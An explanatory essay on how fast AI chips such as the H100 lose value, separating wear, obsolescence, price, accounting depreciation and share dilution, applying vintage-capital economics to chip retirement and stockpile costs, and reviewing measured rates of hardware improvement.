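# How Fast AI Chips Lose Value, and What That Means for Compute Stockpiles and Compute Thresholds

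## What a compute stockpile is and the ways it can lose value

A compute stockpile is a store of AI chips that a firm or government buys before it needs them, in case it cannot buy them later. "Compute" means computing power. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 are well-known examples, and Google and Amazon design their own.

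Buyers have some reason to fear a shortage. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. During the 2023 shortage, the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000, which *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) links to speculative hoarding. Fear of a shortage also motivates proposals for national chip reserves.

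A chip can fall behind newer models and still hold its price for a while. A new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months and does more work per dollar, so the usual objection to stockpiling chips is that they lose value quickly. But rental prices for several older models rose through 2026. Much of the confusion on this subject comes from using "depreciation" to mean both falling behind newer chips and falling in price.

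### Operations, speeds and H100-equivalents

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these steps it performs per second. An H100 reaches at most about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, because halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput.

The largest training run that Epoch AI had listed by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One H100 running at full speed would take about 16,000 years to do this. A hundred thousand H100s would take about two months, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

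Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the figure for the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's Trainium2 at roughly two-thirds. A stockpile's size in H100-equivalents is therefore a measure of its combined peak speed.

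H100-equivalents are based on paper specifications, which is a weakness. Inference, or running a trained model for users, depends heavily on a chip's memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that newer chips have improved more at such work than their arithmetic speed implies. If so, a count in H100-equivalents overstates what a stockpile of old chips can do.

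### Why a chip is not a barrel

Terry Duffy, the head of the exchange operator CME Group, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century," according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. CME has announced compute futures, contracts that let buyers and sellers fix a price today for compute in a later month. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), the unit traded is one H100 running for one hour, and each contract covers 730 of these hours, or about a month.

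Unlike oil, a chip's computing time cannot be stored. Oil can sit in a tank for five years and still be burned, but an H100 that is idle on Monday cannot do two days' work on Tuesday.

Chip-hours can't be stored, and this affects their price. If oil for delivery in a year costs more than oil today plus a year of interest and tank rent, a trader can buy oil now, store it, sell it forward and keep the difference. This trade, called cash-and-carry, keeps present and future prices in line. Nobody can do it with chip-hours. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* cites a working paper that reached this conclusion using market data. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025), an earlier work on renting out quantum computers, starts from the fact that computing time can't be stored. It derives a forward price equal to the later market price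 discounted at the risk-free interest rate, with no term for storage.

In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, asked the public whether compute can be stored. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers on that request, treats the answer as obvious and calls compute "a commodity that cannot be stored".

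Unused chip-hours cannot be stored. Chips can, but after a year in storage a chip is a year older relative to the chips then on sale. *AI Token Futures Market* counts this as a basic obstacle to trading futures on the chips themselves, because the chip model named in a twelve-month contract may be obsolete by the delivery date.

A compute stockpile stores capacity, meaning the ability to compute at a certain speed once the owner switches the chips on. It is more like a shed full of generators than a tank of fuel. This helps the owner in one respect, because a chip, unlike fuel, can be used for years after it leaves the reserve. But the owner loses the computation the chips could have done while idle. Ten thousand H100s left in boxes for a year could have performed up to 3×10^26 FLOP, more than half of what Grok 4's training took.

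*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that short payback periods usually make up for the short economic life of AI hardware, because a new data centre typically earns back its initial outlay within a few quarters. Stored chips earn nothing to offset their loss of value. They are also a poor reserve without a building and a power supply, since the owner would still have to find both in an emergency.

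An owner can avoid much of this by putting the chips to work and recalling them in a crisis. How useful such a reserve is depends on how easily the owner can interrupt the work. Chips running the owner's low-priority jobs are easy to recall, but chips rented to customers on long contracts provide almost no reserve.

The only way to store computation itself is to do the work now and keep the result. Training a model turns FLOP into the model's weights, a file of numbers that does not wear out and that the owner can copy at almost no cost. But the owner must decide today what to compute, so this does not help someone who wants computing power in 2028 for a method that nobody has invented yet.

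A trained model loses value too. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures how fast individual model versions lose value, and treats any decline entirely as obsolescence caused by competitors' releases. Whether training early is a good trade therefore depends on whether the model loses value faster than the chips.

### Five things that people call depreciation

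The history of a single H100, bought by a firm in 2023, separates the five meanings.

Physical wear is failure or loss of function through use and age. By late 2026 this H100 has reached about the age at which data centres commonly retire chips, usually while the chips still work. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a model from 2018, and ran it for a year. They stress-tested the chips beforehand to weed out bad ones and provisioned 10% more than they needed. Old chips need this kind of screening and spare capacity, and the heat of constant use may raise failure rates further. But wear on this scale would not ruin a stockpile, and chips kept unused in storage should wear even less.

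Obsolescence is the loss of value that occurs when newer chips do the same work more cheaply, even though the old chip works as well as before. Compared with the 2023 H100, the B200, which Nvidia began to ship in late 2024, does two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic for about one and a half times the price and 1.7 times the power. The price and power ratios come from Epoch AI's sales data, which also show that Nvidia's sales of H100 and H200 chips fell from about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to about 127,000 a year later. An obsolete chip usually moves to lighter work before it leaves service. For leading chips since the V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and the chips stayed in wide use after that.

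A chip's market price is what someone will pay for it now. Cao and colleagues found second-hand H100s priced at $18,500 in March 2026. A chip bought for $25,000 in 2023 had therefore lost about a quarter of its value, and one bought for $40,000 at the height of the shortage had lost more than half.

That spread points to two separate forces. Economic depreciation is the part of the fall that is due to age, which can be isolated by comparing the prices of an old chip and a newer one on the same day. Revaluation is a change over time in the price of chips of all ages, when demand surges or supply catches up. The two can move a chip's price in opposite directions. If every AI company suddenly wants more chips, an H100's price may rise even as it falls further behind a B200's.

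The accounting charge is the yearly expense a company records as it spreads the cost of a chip over its book life, the number of years the company expects to use it. The big owners use five or six years. A firm that paid $30,000 for an H100 at the end of 2023 and spreads the cost evenly over six years records $5,000 a year, so the chip's book value was about $18,750 in March 2026.

That is almost exactly the second-hand price, but only by coincidence, because the firm fixed the schedule in advance. Had it paid $40,000, its books would have shown $25,000 for a chip that fetched $18,500. The investor Michael Burry thinks such schedules are far too generous. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Ma (2025), *What happens to old AI chips*. Whether or not he is right, changing the schedule changes reported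 profits but not the chip itself.

Share dilution is the fall in a fixed stock's share of the world's computing power as others add more. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023 and about 16.5 million by September 2025, so the share held by our firm's one H100 fell by about 90%. The estimates leave out some makers' early sales and do not subtract retired chips, but neither gap is large enough to change the overall result.

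This loss can occur even if the chip is brand new and has risen in price. It is steeper against a fast-growing rival than against the world as a whole. A holder of 10,000 H100s at the end of 2023 had about a tenth as much computing power as OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the time. Two years later OpenAI had 1.7 million, and the same stockpile equaled 0.6% of that. To keep a constant share of the world's stock through 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that stock tripled, a holder would have had to triple its own.

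### Hoarders, rivals and regulators

Governments also use two kinds of compute threshold to decide when rules apply. A training-compute threshold applies to a model once the total FLOP used to train it passes a set number. A chip-performance threshold applies to hardware, based on the speed of a chip, the speed of a cluster (many chips wired together) or the number of chips. US export controls on advanced AI chips are of this second kind. As chips improve, a fixed total of FLOP becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can cross a training-compute threshold. A fixed limit on chip speed that once covered only the best products also comes to cover ordinary ones.

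The five kinds of loss therefore matter to different people. A hoarder who plans to run the chips in an emergency can ignore their resale price as long as they still work and can run current models, but a hoarder who borrowed against them cannot. A rival may care mostly about the stockpile's relative size, not its book value. A regulator cares little about the value of any particular chip but a great deal about how fast new chips make computation cheaper. For each of them, the question is whether the losses that matter to them happen fast enough to make a stockpile a bad purchase or a threshold a bad rule.

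## Economic theory: why a working machine is retired

The owner of the H100 bought in 2023 will probably switch it off while it still works. Economists explained this behaviour around 1960 for factory machinery, and their explanation fits AI chips fairly well. It gives a rule for when to retire a machine, a formula for what a year of ownership costs, and the conditions under which an old chip can gain value.

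### Machines that keep the technology of their year

In the simplest models of economic growth, all machines are alike, and new knowledge makes old and new machines more productive together. In 1960, Robert Solow instead assumed that a machine embodies the technology of the year it was built, so progress reaches a factory only when the owner buys new equipment. Machines built in the same year form a vintage, and *The Measurement of Capital* (Hulten, 1991) describes how economists try to add vintages of different quality into one total.

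Progress in AI chips is almost entirely "embodied" in new hardware, since no update can turn an H100 into a B200. Software is the exception, because a better program for splitting work among chips speeds up both old and new ones. Economists call this kind of progress "disembodied" because it isn't tied to machines of a particular vintage.

A second idea is that owners can change little about how a machine operates after they buy it. Johansen (1959), in *Substitution versus Fixed Production Coefficients in the Theory of Economic Growth*, noted that most growth models assumed either that machines and labour always combine in fixed proportions or that one can always replace the other. He proposed a compromise in which investors choose among many combinations before they buy but cannot change the combination afterwards. The economist Edmund Phelps later named this the putty-clay model. In 1972,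 Johansen recommended testing the idea by simply inspecting production equipment and talking with engineers and technicians. A chip buyer can likewise choose a design that uses more or less electricity per operation, but can do little to change this afterwards except run the chip more slowly to save power.

In 1960, W. E. G. Salter pictured a whole industry by ordering its plants from lowest to highest running cost per unit of output and comparing each cost with the market price. *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement* (Førsund and Hjalmarsson, 2008) redraws his picture. A plant whose running cost is below the price earns something toward its purchase cost. Alfred Marshall called this margin the quasi-rent in 1890. For a chip, it is the operating surplus, meaning what the chip earns minus the cost of running it. A plant whose running cost is above the price loses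 money on every unit, so its owner shuts it down.

Unlike existing plant, new plant must be expected to cover its purchase price as well as its running costs, because the investor has not yet spent the money. When the expected price of output is high enough, investors build, output grows, the price falls, and the plant with the highest running cost closes. Førsund and Hjalmarsson add that where nobody coordinates investment, the price may fall further than investors expected, making a project less profitable than it looked. This could happen in a rush to build data centres.

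Old and new machines can run side by side for years because the owners of the old ones have already paid for them. Harcourt's *Pay Policy, Accumulation and Productivity* describes the stock of equipment as always a mixture of old and new, in proportions that depend largely on the level and growth of wages. For chips, electricity costs take the place of wages.

Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, called obsolescence "the erosion of quasirents through the competition of newer and more efficient plant". In his account, a machine's life ends when it physically wears out or can no longer cover its running costs. Førsund and Hjalmarsson derive the running-cost rule formally. In their model, a firm chooses a machine's inputs and lifetime together to maximise the present value of the machine's surpluses minus its purchase price, and it should retire the machine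 when the surplus reaches zero. The purchase price does not enter this condition, although it affects which machine the firm buys.

The derivation assumes that the firm knows future prices, runs the machine at full capacity until it is retired, pays nothing for maintenance and gets nothing for scrap. The last assumption is wrong for chips, which have a second-hand market. An owner who can sell a chip for $5,000 should sell it once the surpluses they could still earn from it are worth less than $5,000. The chip then moves to someone with cheaper electricity or spare room. It is scrapped only when nobody can earn a surplus with it.

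### How old is too old

Suppose that each year's new chip costs the same as last year's and draws the same power, but does a fraction g more work. If the price of a fixed amount of computing stayed above the full cost of doing it on a new chip, buyers would order more new chips until it fell. So the price drops each year by a factor of 1/(1 + g), and so does the revenue of an old chip, whose output never changes. Write R for a chip's revenue in its first year and w for its yearly running cost. At age a, its surplus is

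R / (1 + g)^a − w

and this reaches zero at age

T = ln(R / w) / ln(1 + g).

R depends on the other quantities because investors keep buying chips until the surpluses over a chip's life, discounted at the interest rate r, just repay its price P. The retirement age therefore depends on the rate of improvement, the interest rate, and the chip's price relative to its yearly running cost.

In this hypothetical example, a chip costs $30,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so running the chip continuously costs $981 a year, with no other running costs counted. Interest is 10%, and each year's new chips do 30% more work for the same money and power. To repay its price, the chip has to earn $12,260 in its first year, or $1.40 an hour.

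| Year | Revenue from the chip's work | Surplus after electricity | Value of the chip at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,260 | $11,280 | $21,720 |
| 2 | $9,430 | $8,450 | $15,440 |
| 3 | $7,250 | $6,270 | $10,710 |
| 4 | $5,580 | $4,600 | $7,190 |
| 5 | $4,290 | $3,310 | $4,590 |
| 6 | $3,300 | $2,320 | $2,730 |
| 7 | $2,540 | $1,560 | $1,450 |
| 8 | $1,950 | $970 | $620 |
| 9 | $1,500 | $520 | $160 |
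| 10 | $1,160 | $170 | 0 |
| 11 | $890 | −$90 | 0 |

The owner switches the chip off after ten years because in the eleventh its work would sell for $890, less than the $981 of electricity needed to run it. By then, new chips do almost 14 times as much work, and doing the old chip's work on a new one costs less, including a share of the purchase price, than powering the old chip.

The chip loses most of its value long before it is retired. Its price has fallen 64% after three years and 85% after five, when it still works as fast as ever and has half its life left. Its value falls faster than the price of computing, which drops 23% a year in this example, because the electricity bill stays fixed while revenue shrinks. Electricity takes 8% of revenue in the first year and 85% in the tenth.

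The retirement age is only moderately sensitive to the assumptions. If new chips improved by 60% a year instead of 30%, the chip would last seven years instead of ten. Faster improvement makes revenue fall faster, but investors who foresee this will buy only if revenue starts higher. Doubling the price of electricity would cut the chip's life from ten years to eight.

New chip generations come out less than once a year, so a real chip's value falls in steps. Few chips run every hour of the year, and some fail. The 30% figure is a guess of roughly the right size, and engineering measurements can replace it.

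### What a year of ownership costs

An owner who uses a chip for a year pays no rent, but the year still costs something. Dale Jorgenson worked out how much in 1963, and Hulten gives the formula in a form that allows for a machine's age. Slightly rearranged, it is

user cost = P × [r + δ − π(1 − δ)].

Here P is the chip's price at the start of the year, r is the interest rate, δ is the year's economic depreciation as a share of P, and π is the revaluation the owner expects over the year. The factor (1 − δ) appears because a general rise in prices applies only to the value that remains after ageing.

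For the chip in the table, interest is 10% of the price, first-year depreciation is 27.6%, and revaluation is zero. The user cost is therefore 37.6% of $30,000, or about $11,280. This equals the first-year surplus because investors buy chips until a chip earns just enough to cover the cost of owning it.

A chip in storage costs its owner the same amount and earns nothing. A stockpile of 10,000 such chips, bought for $300 million, would cost about $113 million to hold for the first year. An owner who expects chip prices in general to rise can subtract the expected gain, but in this example they would have to rise 52% within the year to offset the whole cost.

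*The estimation of economic depreciation using vintage asset prices* (Hulten and Wykoff, 1981) used the prices of assets of different ages to measure δ. National accountants now define depreciation as the fall in value with age at a given date. Comparing the price of a two-year-old chip this year with the price of a two-year-old chip last year gives π.

The table can show how the two forces combine. In its second year, the chip's price falls from $21,720 to $15,440, a loss of 29%. If a surge in demand raised the price of every chip by 20% during that year, the chip would sell for about $18,500, a loss of only 15%, even though it had fallen behind newer chips just as fast. If the general rise were more than 41%, the chip would sell for more than it did a year earlier.

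Studies define revaluation differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Those that track the price of a whole chip count the value it loses when better models arrive as depreciation. Those that track the price of a fixed amount of computing may count the same loss as revaluation, because that price falls every year.

Wykoff argues that a rational user of old equipment makes the same decisions whether its value fell through wear or through obsolescence. That is right for someone deciding whether to keep running a chip, who needs to know only what it will earn from now on. It is less true for someone deciding whether to store one, because storage prevents most of the wear but none of the obsolescence. A stockpiler would therefore want to know how much of δ comes from each.

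Hulten also warns that a large group of machines may not age the way a single machine does. A chip may work at full speed until it fails, but the chips in a batch fail at different times, so the batch's output declines gradually. The price of a machine also falls while its output stays constant. In Hulten's example, a machine that lasts exactly ten years loses no productive power between its eighth and ninth years, but it loses a good deal of its price because it is near the end of its life. Chips would lose value this way even if nobody designed a better one.

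### Why prices alone cannot tell age from progress

Even a large set of second-hand prices cannot show how much of a chip's loss in value comes from wear, how much from better new chips and how much from the state of the market, as Hall (1968) found in *Technical change and capital from the point of view of the dual*. A chip's age is today's date minus the date of its vintage, so none of these three numbers can change while the other two stay the same.

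Hulten sets out the algebra. Let the price of a fixed quality of machine change at rate π over time, let each vintage be better than the last by γ, and let wear take δ a year (here wear alone, unlike in the user-cost formula). The logarithm of the price of a machine of age s at date t is then, apart from a constant,

(π + γ)t − (δ + γ)s.

From price data we can measure π + γ, the rate at which the price of machines of a given age changes from year to year, and δ + γ, the rate at which price falls with age on any one day. These two sums are not enough to determine π, γ and δ separately.

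Suppose that on any given day a chip sells for 25% less than one a year younger, and that the price of a new chip never changes. One explanation is that chips do not wear, each year's new chips do a third more work than the last year's, and the price of computing falls 25% a year. Another is that chips lose a quarter of their capacity to wear each year, each year's new chips are no better than the last year's, and the price of computing is constant. Both explanations predict the same prices for new and used chips in every year, but chips stored in a warehouse would hold their value only under the second.

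Hall's difficulty concerns steady trends, so a sudden shortage would still show up as a jump in all prices at one date. Separating the trends requires information from outside the price data, and Hall suggested using the machine's measured characteristics, such as size, weight and power. This works better for chips than for most equipment, because chip manufacturers publish speed, memory and power draw. Jorgenson's *Empirical Studies of Depreciation* (1996) treats Hall's model of asset prices as the common basis for empirical work on depreciation and on quality-adjusted prices.

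As Hulten points out, the method captures only improvements that show up in the price. Published specifications also miss some of what makes a chip useful, such as how well it works with existing software. The alternative is to assume a value for one of the three rates. For chips, the natural choice is to set wear to zero, or to a small number taken from failure records, and treat the rest of the value lost with age as obsolescence. This assumption is reasonable for a chip a few years old but doubtful for one that has run hot for ten years.

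### Scarce power and scarce chips

The ten-year life in the example assumes that operators can buy unlimited new chips at $30,000 each and unlimited electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. In practice, operators have been short of both chips and grid connections. The chip shortage raises an old chip's value, while the shortage of grid connections lowers it.

Suppose first that power is scarce, so data centres have no room for more chips, and that the space and power connection for one chip rent for $3,000 a year on top of electricity. An old chip now has to earn $3,981 a year to cover both. By the same calculation, the owner retires it after six years instead of ten. In its seventh year the chip would still have earned about $2,700 more than its electricity cost, but a new chip in the same place could do almost five times the work and cover the full $3,000 rent. The owner retires the old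 chip earlier even though computing is more expensive in this case (the chip earns $17,730 in its first year). When the operator is short of power, how long a chip stays in use depends on how much work it does per kilowatt.

Suppose instead that power is plentiful but new chips are scarce. Buyers can no longer hold down the price of computing by ordering more hardware, so demand sets the price. Chips that would have been scrapped stay in service because someone will pay for their output. In Salter's terms, the new plant that would have displaced the old plant is not available.

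Suppose the price of computing stays level for two years and then resumes falling 23% a year. At two years old, our chip still has the same future earnings as on the day its owner bought it. It is worth $30,000 rather than the $15,440 in the table, and it will run for twelve years instead of ten.

A new chip bought at that moment does 69% more work, and by the same arithmetic it is worth about $55,100 to a buyer. If the manufacturer still charges $30,000, buyers will queue for the chip and it will resell above the list price, much as happened with the H100 in 2023. The old chip is worth 54% of the new one, compared with 51% without the shortage. Its value relative to the new chip is therefore nearly the same in either case, but its price in dollars halves without the shortage and doesn't change with it. A somewhat longer shortage would have raised that price above what the owner paid.

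The real H100 falls between these cases. According to the table, a chip bought for $30,000 at the end of 2023 would be worth about $14,000 in March 2026, but Cao and colleagues found second-hand H100s at $18,500 that month. The higher price could be due to a chip shortage, improvement slower than 30% a year, or an error in any of the other assumed inputs, and we can't tell which from one price.

When power and new chips are both scarce, an operator retires a working chip early only if a better one is ready to replace it. A large company with a reserved supply of new chips but no spare power will replace its old chips, and may sell them to a smaller company that has power but no place in the queue for new chips. An operator that can't get new chips keeps its old ones, however much the space is worth to others.

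This matters for stockpiles because they insure against a shortage of new chips, and old chips hold their value in such a shortage. A stockpile fails as insurance if the shortage is of power instead. It is also a poor investment in ordinary years, when neither chips nor power is short and the stockpiled chips lose value as in the table.

### What trained models show about chips

The most thorough recent attempt to apply this theory to AI concerns models instead of hardware. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, January 2026), since rewritten as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, treats each released version of a model as a machine of a given vintage. Model weights do not wear out, so versions test the theory more cleanly than any physical machine.

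A study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' AI models, found that a typical leading model version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took roughly four-fifths of the lost share, and the company's own newer versions took most of the rest. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss, because companies rarely change a version's price after release.

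Yet the dollars that a typical leading version brought in fell by only 8% over the year, because spending on the marketplace grew about twelvefold. This is an extreme case of the split between depreciation and revaluation. Zhang and Zhang measure depreciation by the fall in a version's share, and they count the growth of the market as revaluation because it benefits versions of every age. They think the marketplace probably grew faster than the wider market. If spending had grown only as fast as the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, the typical version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

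They face Hall's problem too, since a version's age in weeks is the current week minus its release week. They get around it by using an outside fact about whose share grew when the old version's shrank.

Zhang and Zhang also put their depreciation rate into Jorgenson's formula. At 10% interest, a version has to earn back its value in about four months. They find that companies withdraw versions long after the value has gone. The median version stays available for 16 months. By the time its maker gives final notice, typically 11 months after release, it has about 2.5% of its peak share left.

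Chips also lose value early, and owners retire them late. The chip in the table has lost 85% of its value halfway through its working life, so inferring its depreciation from the date when owners unplug such chips would badly underestimate it. The separation of ageing from market growth also applies to chips, as does the finding that the rate depends on use. In programming, a leading version's share halves in nine weeks, while in trivia it takes 37 weeks. Zhang and Zhang measured no decline in translation. Older chips move from frontier training to lighter work, which suggests a similar difference for hardware.

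Better AI models can replace old ones faster than better chips can replace old chips. A company can copy a better model onto as many machines as it has, so a new version can take over most of a market within weeks of its release. Better chips have to be manufactured one at a time, and the old chips' output is still needed until factories have made enough of them. The owner of an old chip can also cut the price. Customers who want a fixed amount of arithmetic will use a slow chip if it is cheap enough, whereas a programmer may not want a worse model at any price. Scarcity can also make an old chip appreciate, but a model version can't become scarce in the same way because its owner can always make another copy.

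Zhang and Zhang calculate that versions depreciate about ten times as fast as the servers that run them. They measured the rate for versions but took the servers' rate from the useful lives companies assume in their accounts, so the comparison gives little evidence of how fast chips lose market value.

### The rates have to come from elsewhere

The same theory, applied to one hypothetical chip, has produced working lives of six, seven, eight, ten and twelve years, depending on how fast new chips improve, what power costs, and which resource is scarce. The theory does not determine the values of these inputs. In his 1967 survey, Solow called the stream of surpluses over a machine's life the key concept of the putty-clay model, and asked whether anyone could collect such "life cycle" data on revenues and costs.

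Economists have often chosen their assumptions about how machines lose value for convenience. James Tobin, in a comment printed with Solow's survey, complained that the usual assumption, a constant percentage loss each year, contradicted common sense and was popular because it fitted neatly into growth models. Even the retirement of machines, which the theory was built to explain, can't be observed directly, so Oulton (1989), in *Productivity growth in manufacturing, 1963-85*, had to infer scrapping from a vintage model. He estimated that new investment and scrapping played a substantial part in the differences in productivity growth between industries in the 1960s and 1970s, but not in the 1980s.

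## Engineering measurements of improvement and failure

The worked example assumed that each year's new chips do 30% more work for the same money and power, and that chips do not break. Measurements of speed per dollar suggest that 30% is at the low end, and operators' records suggest that breakdowns reduce a chip's value much less than improvements in new chips do.

### Four generations of Nvidia chips

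Nvidia's newest chip on sale is Rubin, which it sells mainly in racks of 72. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported the results of Rubin's first full quarter, which ended in October 2026. The table compares Rubin with three earlier chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read data from the memory beside it, in trillions of bytes per second (TB/s). Rated power is the sustained power draw that the cooling has to handle.

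| Chip | Released | Peak 8-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rated power (watts) | Peak speed per watt (A100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 400 | 1 |
| H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 700 | 1.8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1,200 | 2.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | about 17.5 | 20.5 | 1,800 to 2,300 | 4.9 to 6.2 |

The B200's speed and power figures are for the version in Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalogue by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the standard version as about 10% slower and also gives the bandwidth of the H100 and B200. Nvidia advertises Rubin at 35 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second for training, so its 8-bit speed should be about half that. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia raised Rubin's planned memory bandwidth from 13 TB/s to 20.5 TB/s. Rubin's power rating depends on how the operator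 runs it. According to *NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a post by the chip-rental company Vast.ai, the extra 500 watts at the higher rating could let the chip hold a higher speed for longer.

In six years, peak speed rose about 28-fold and memory bandwidth about tenfold. Power per chip rose four- to sixfold, so a large part of the extra speed came from using more electricity. Speed per watt improved five- or sixfold, which is 30% to 36% a year.

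### How fast the whole product line improved

The results of comparing four chips depend on which four one picks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects data on 102 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes) released by Nvidia between 2007 and 2025. For each characteristic, it estimates the constant yearly growth rate that best fits the data.

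| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years |
| Peak 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |
| Peak 16-bit speed per watt (fastest chip of each year) | 55% | 1.6 years |

Speed per dollar is the most important of these measures for an owner, and also the least certain. Nvidia usually doesn't announce a retail price for its largest chips, and big customers negotiate their own prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find a launch price for about a third of the chips, so they left those out of the per-dollar estimates.

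The speeds are also theoretical maximums from Nvidia's documents. They assume a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats.

Some of the growth came from changes that Nvidia can make only once. Its GPUs had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speed for earlier chips. In 2017 Nvidia added units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. Together these changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue, because recent gains have come partly from lower precision and from joining two chips in one package. Epoch AI likewise sees little room left to reduce precision, now that AI work commonly uses 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. If improvement slows, chips bought today will stay useful longer than the H100 did.

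### Performance per dollar, weighted by sales

Buyers spend more on some Nvidia chips than on others, so Epoch AI estimated the average computing power per dollar of all chips sold in each quarter. It multiplied each model's speed by the number sold, added up the results, and divided by total spending. The series covers 24 chip models from six companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

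Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. With only 12 quarters of data, the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66%.

Computing power per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were mostly buying H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as the B200 and its successor, the B300, took over. Someone who bought H100s in early 2023 therefore fell only slightly behind later buyers for about 18 months, and then far behind. By late 2025, a dollar spent on B300s bought 2.9 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s in early 2023. Someone building a stockpile would do best to buy early in a generation, although chips are hardest to get then.

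The two sources differ in several ways that affect the result:

- Del Sozzo and colleagues count every Nvidia model equally over 18 years, while Epoch AI weights chips by sales over three years.
- Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust prices for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's rate would be 45%.
- Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.
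- Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, and uses the format that gives the best result.

The last choice matters a lot for the B300. In Epoch AI's sales data, it is no faster than the B200 at 8 bits and costs $43,000 instead of $37,000, so it does about 14% less 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. But it is much faster at 4 bits, and it delivers about a third more per dollar by the bit-weighted measure. Whether the B300 made the B200 obsolete depends on whether the owner's models can run on 4-bit numbers.

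Older work by Epoch AI found slower growth in performance per dollar, about 30% a year at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to Epoch AI's wider sample of about 170 devices, many of them little used for AI, and its separate trends for ordinary and block-multiplying circuits. Epoch AI's own overview of AI chips still gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, or about 32% a year.

The same overview says that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year and double in efficiency every 2.7 years. These figures do not agree, since 40% annual growth would double efficiency in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years requires only 29% annual growth. The chips in the first table fit the 29% rate better.

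A reasonable range for improvement in speed per dollar is therefore 30% to 50% a year. In the worked example, which assumed 30%, the $30,000 chip lasted ten years and lost 64% of its value in the first three. If new chips instead improve 41% a year for the same money and power, it lasts eight years and loses 74% in the first three. At 49%, it lasts seven years and loses 79%.

### Why peak speed misstates the gap

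A chip's peak speed is a good guide to its performance only when arithmetic is the bottleneck, and in inference it often isn't. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers fills 70 GB of memory, and the chip has to read every weight once to produce one token (a word or part of a word). On an H100 this takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed. Serving many users at once helps, because a single pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. But if the operator keeps the groups small so that replies are fast, memory bandwidth limits the speed.

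For work limited by memory bandwidth, the H100 is only about 1.7 times as fast as the A100, although its peak speed is 3.2 times as high. The A100 has therefore fallen behind less on this work than peak speeds suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak 16-bit speed grew about 32% a year faster than memory bandwidth, so for chips in general, peak speed has increasingly overstated how much faster newer chips are for this work.

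Marketing figures can overstate progress even more. Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024 compares the 16-bit speed of a 2016 chip with the 4-bit speed of the B200, and includes the speedup from a shortcut that works only when at least half the numbers in a block are zero. The claimed gain implies growth of 138% a year, about twice the highest rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for any consistent measure.

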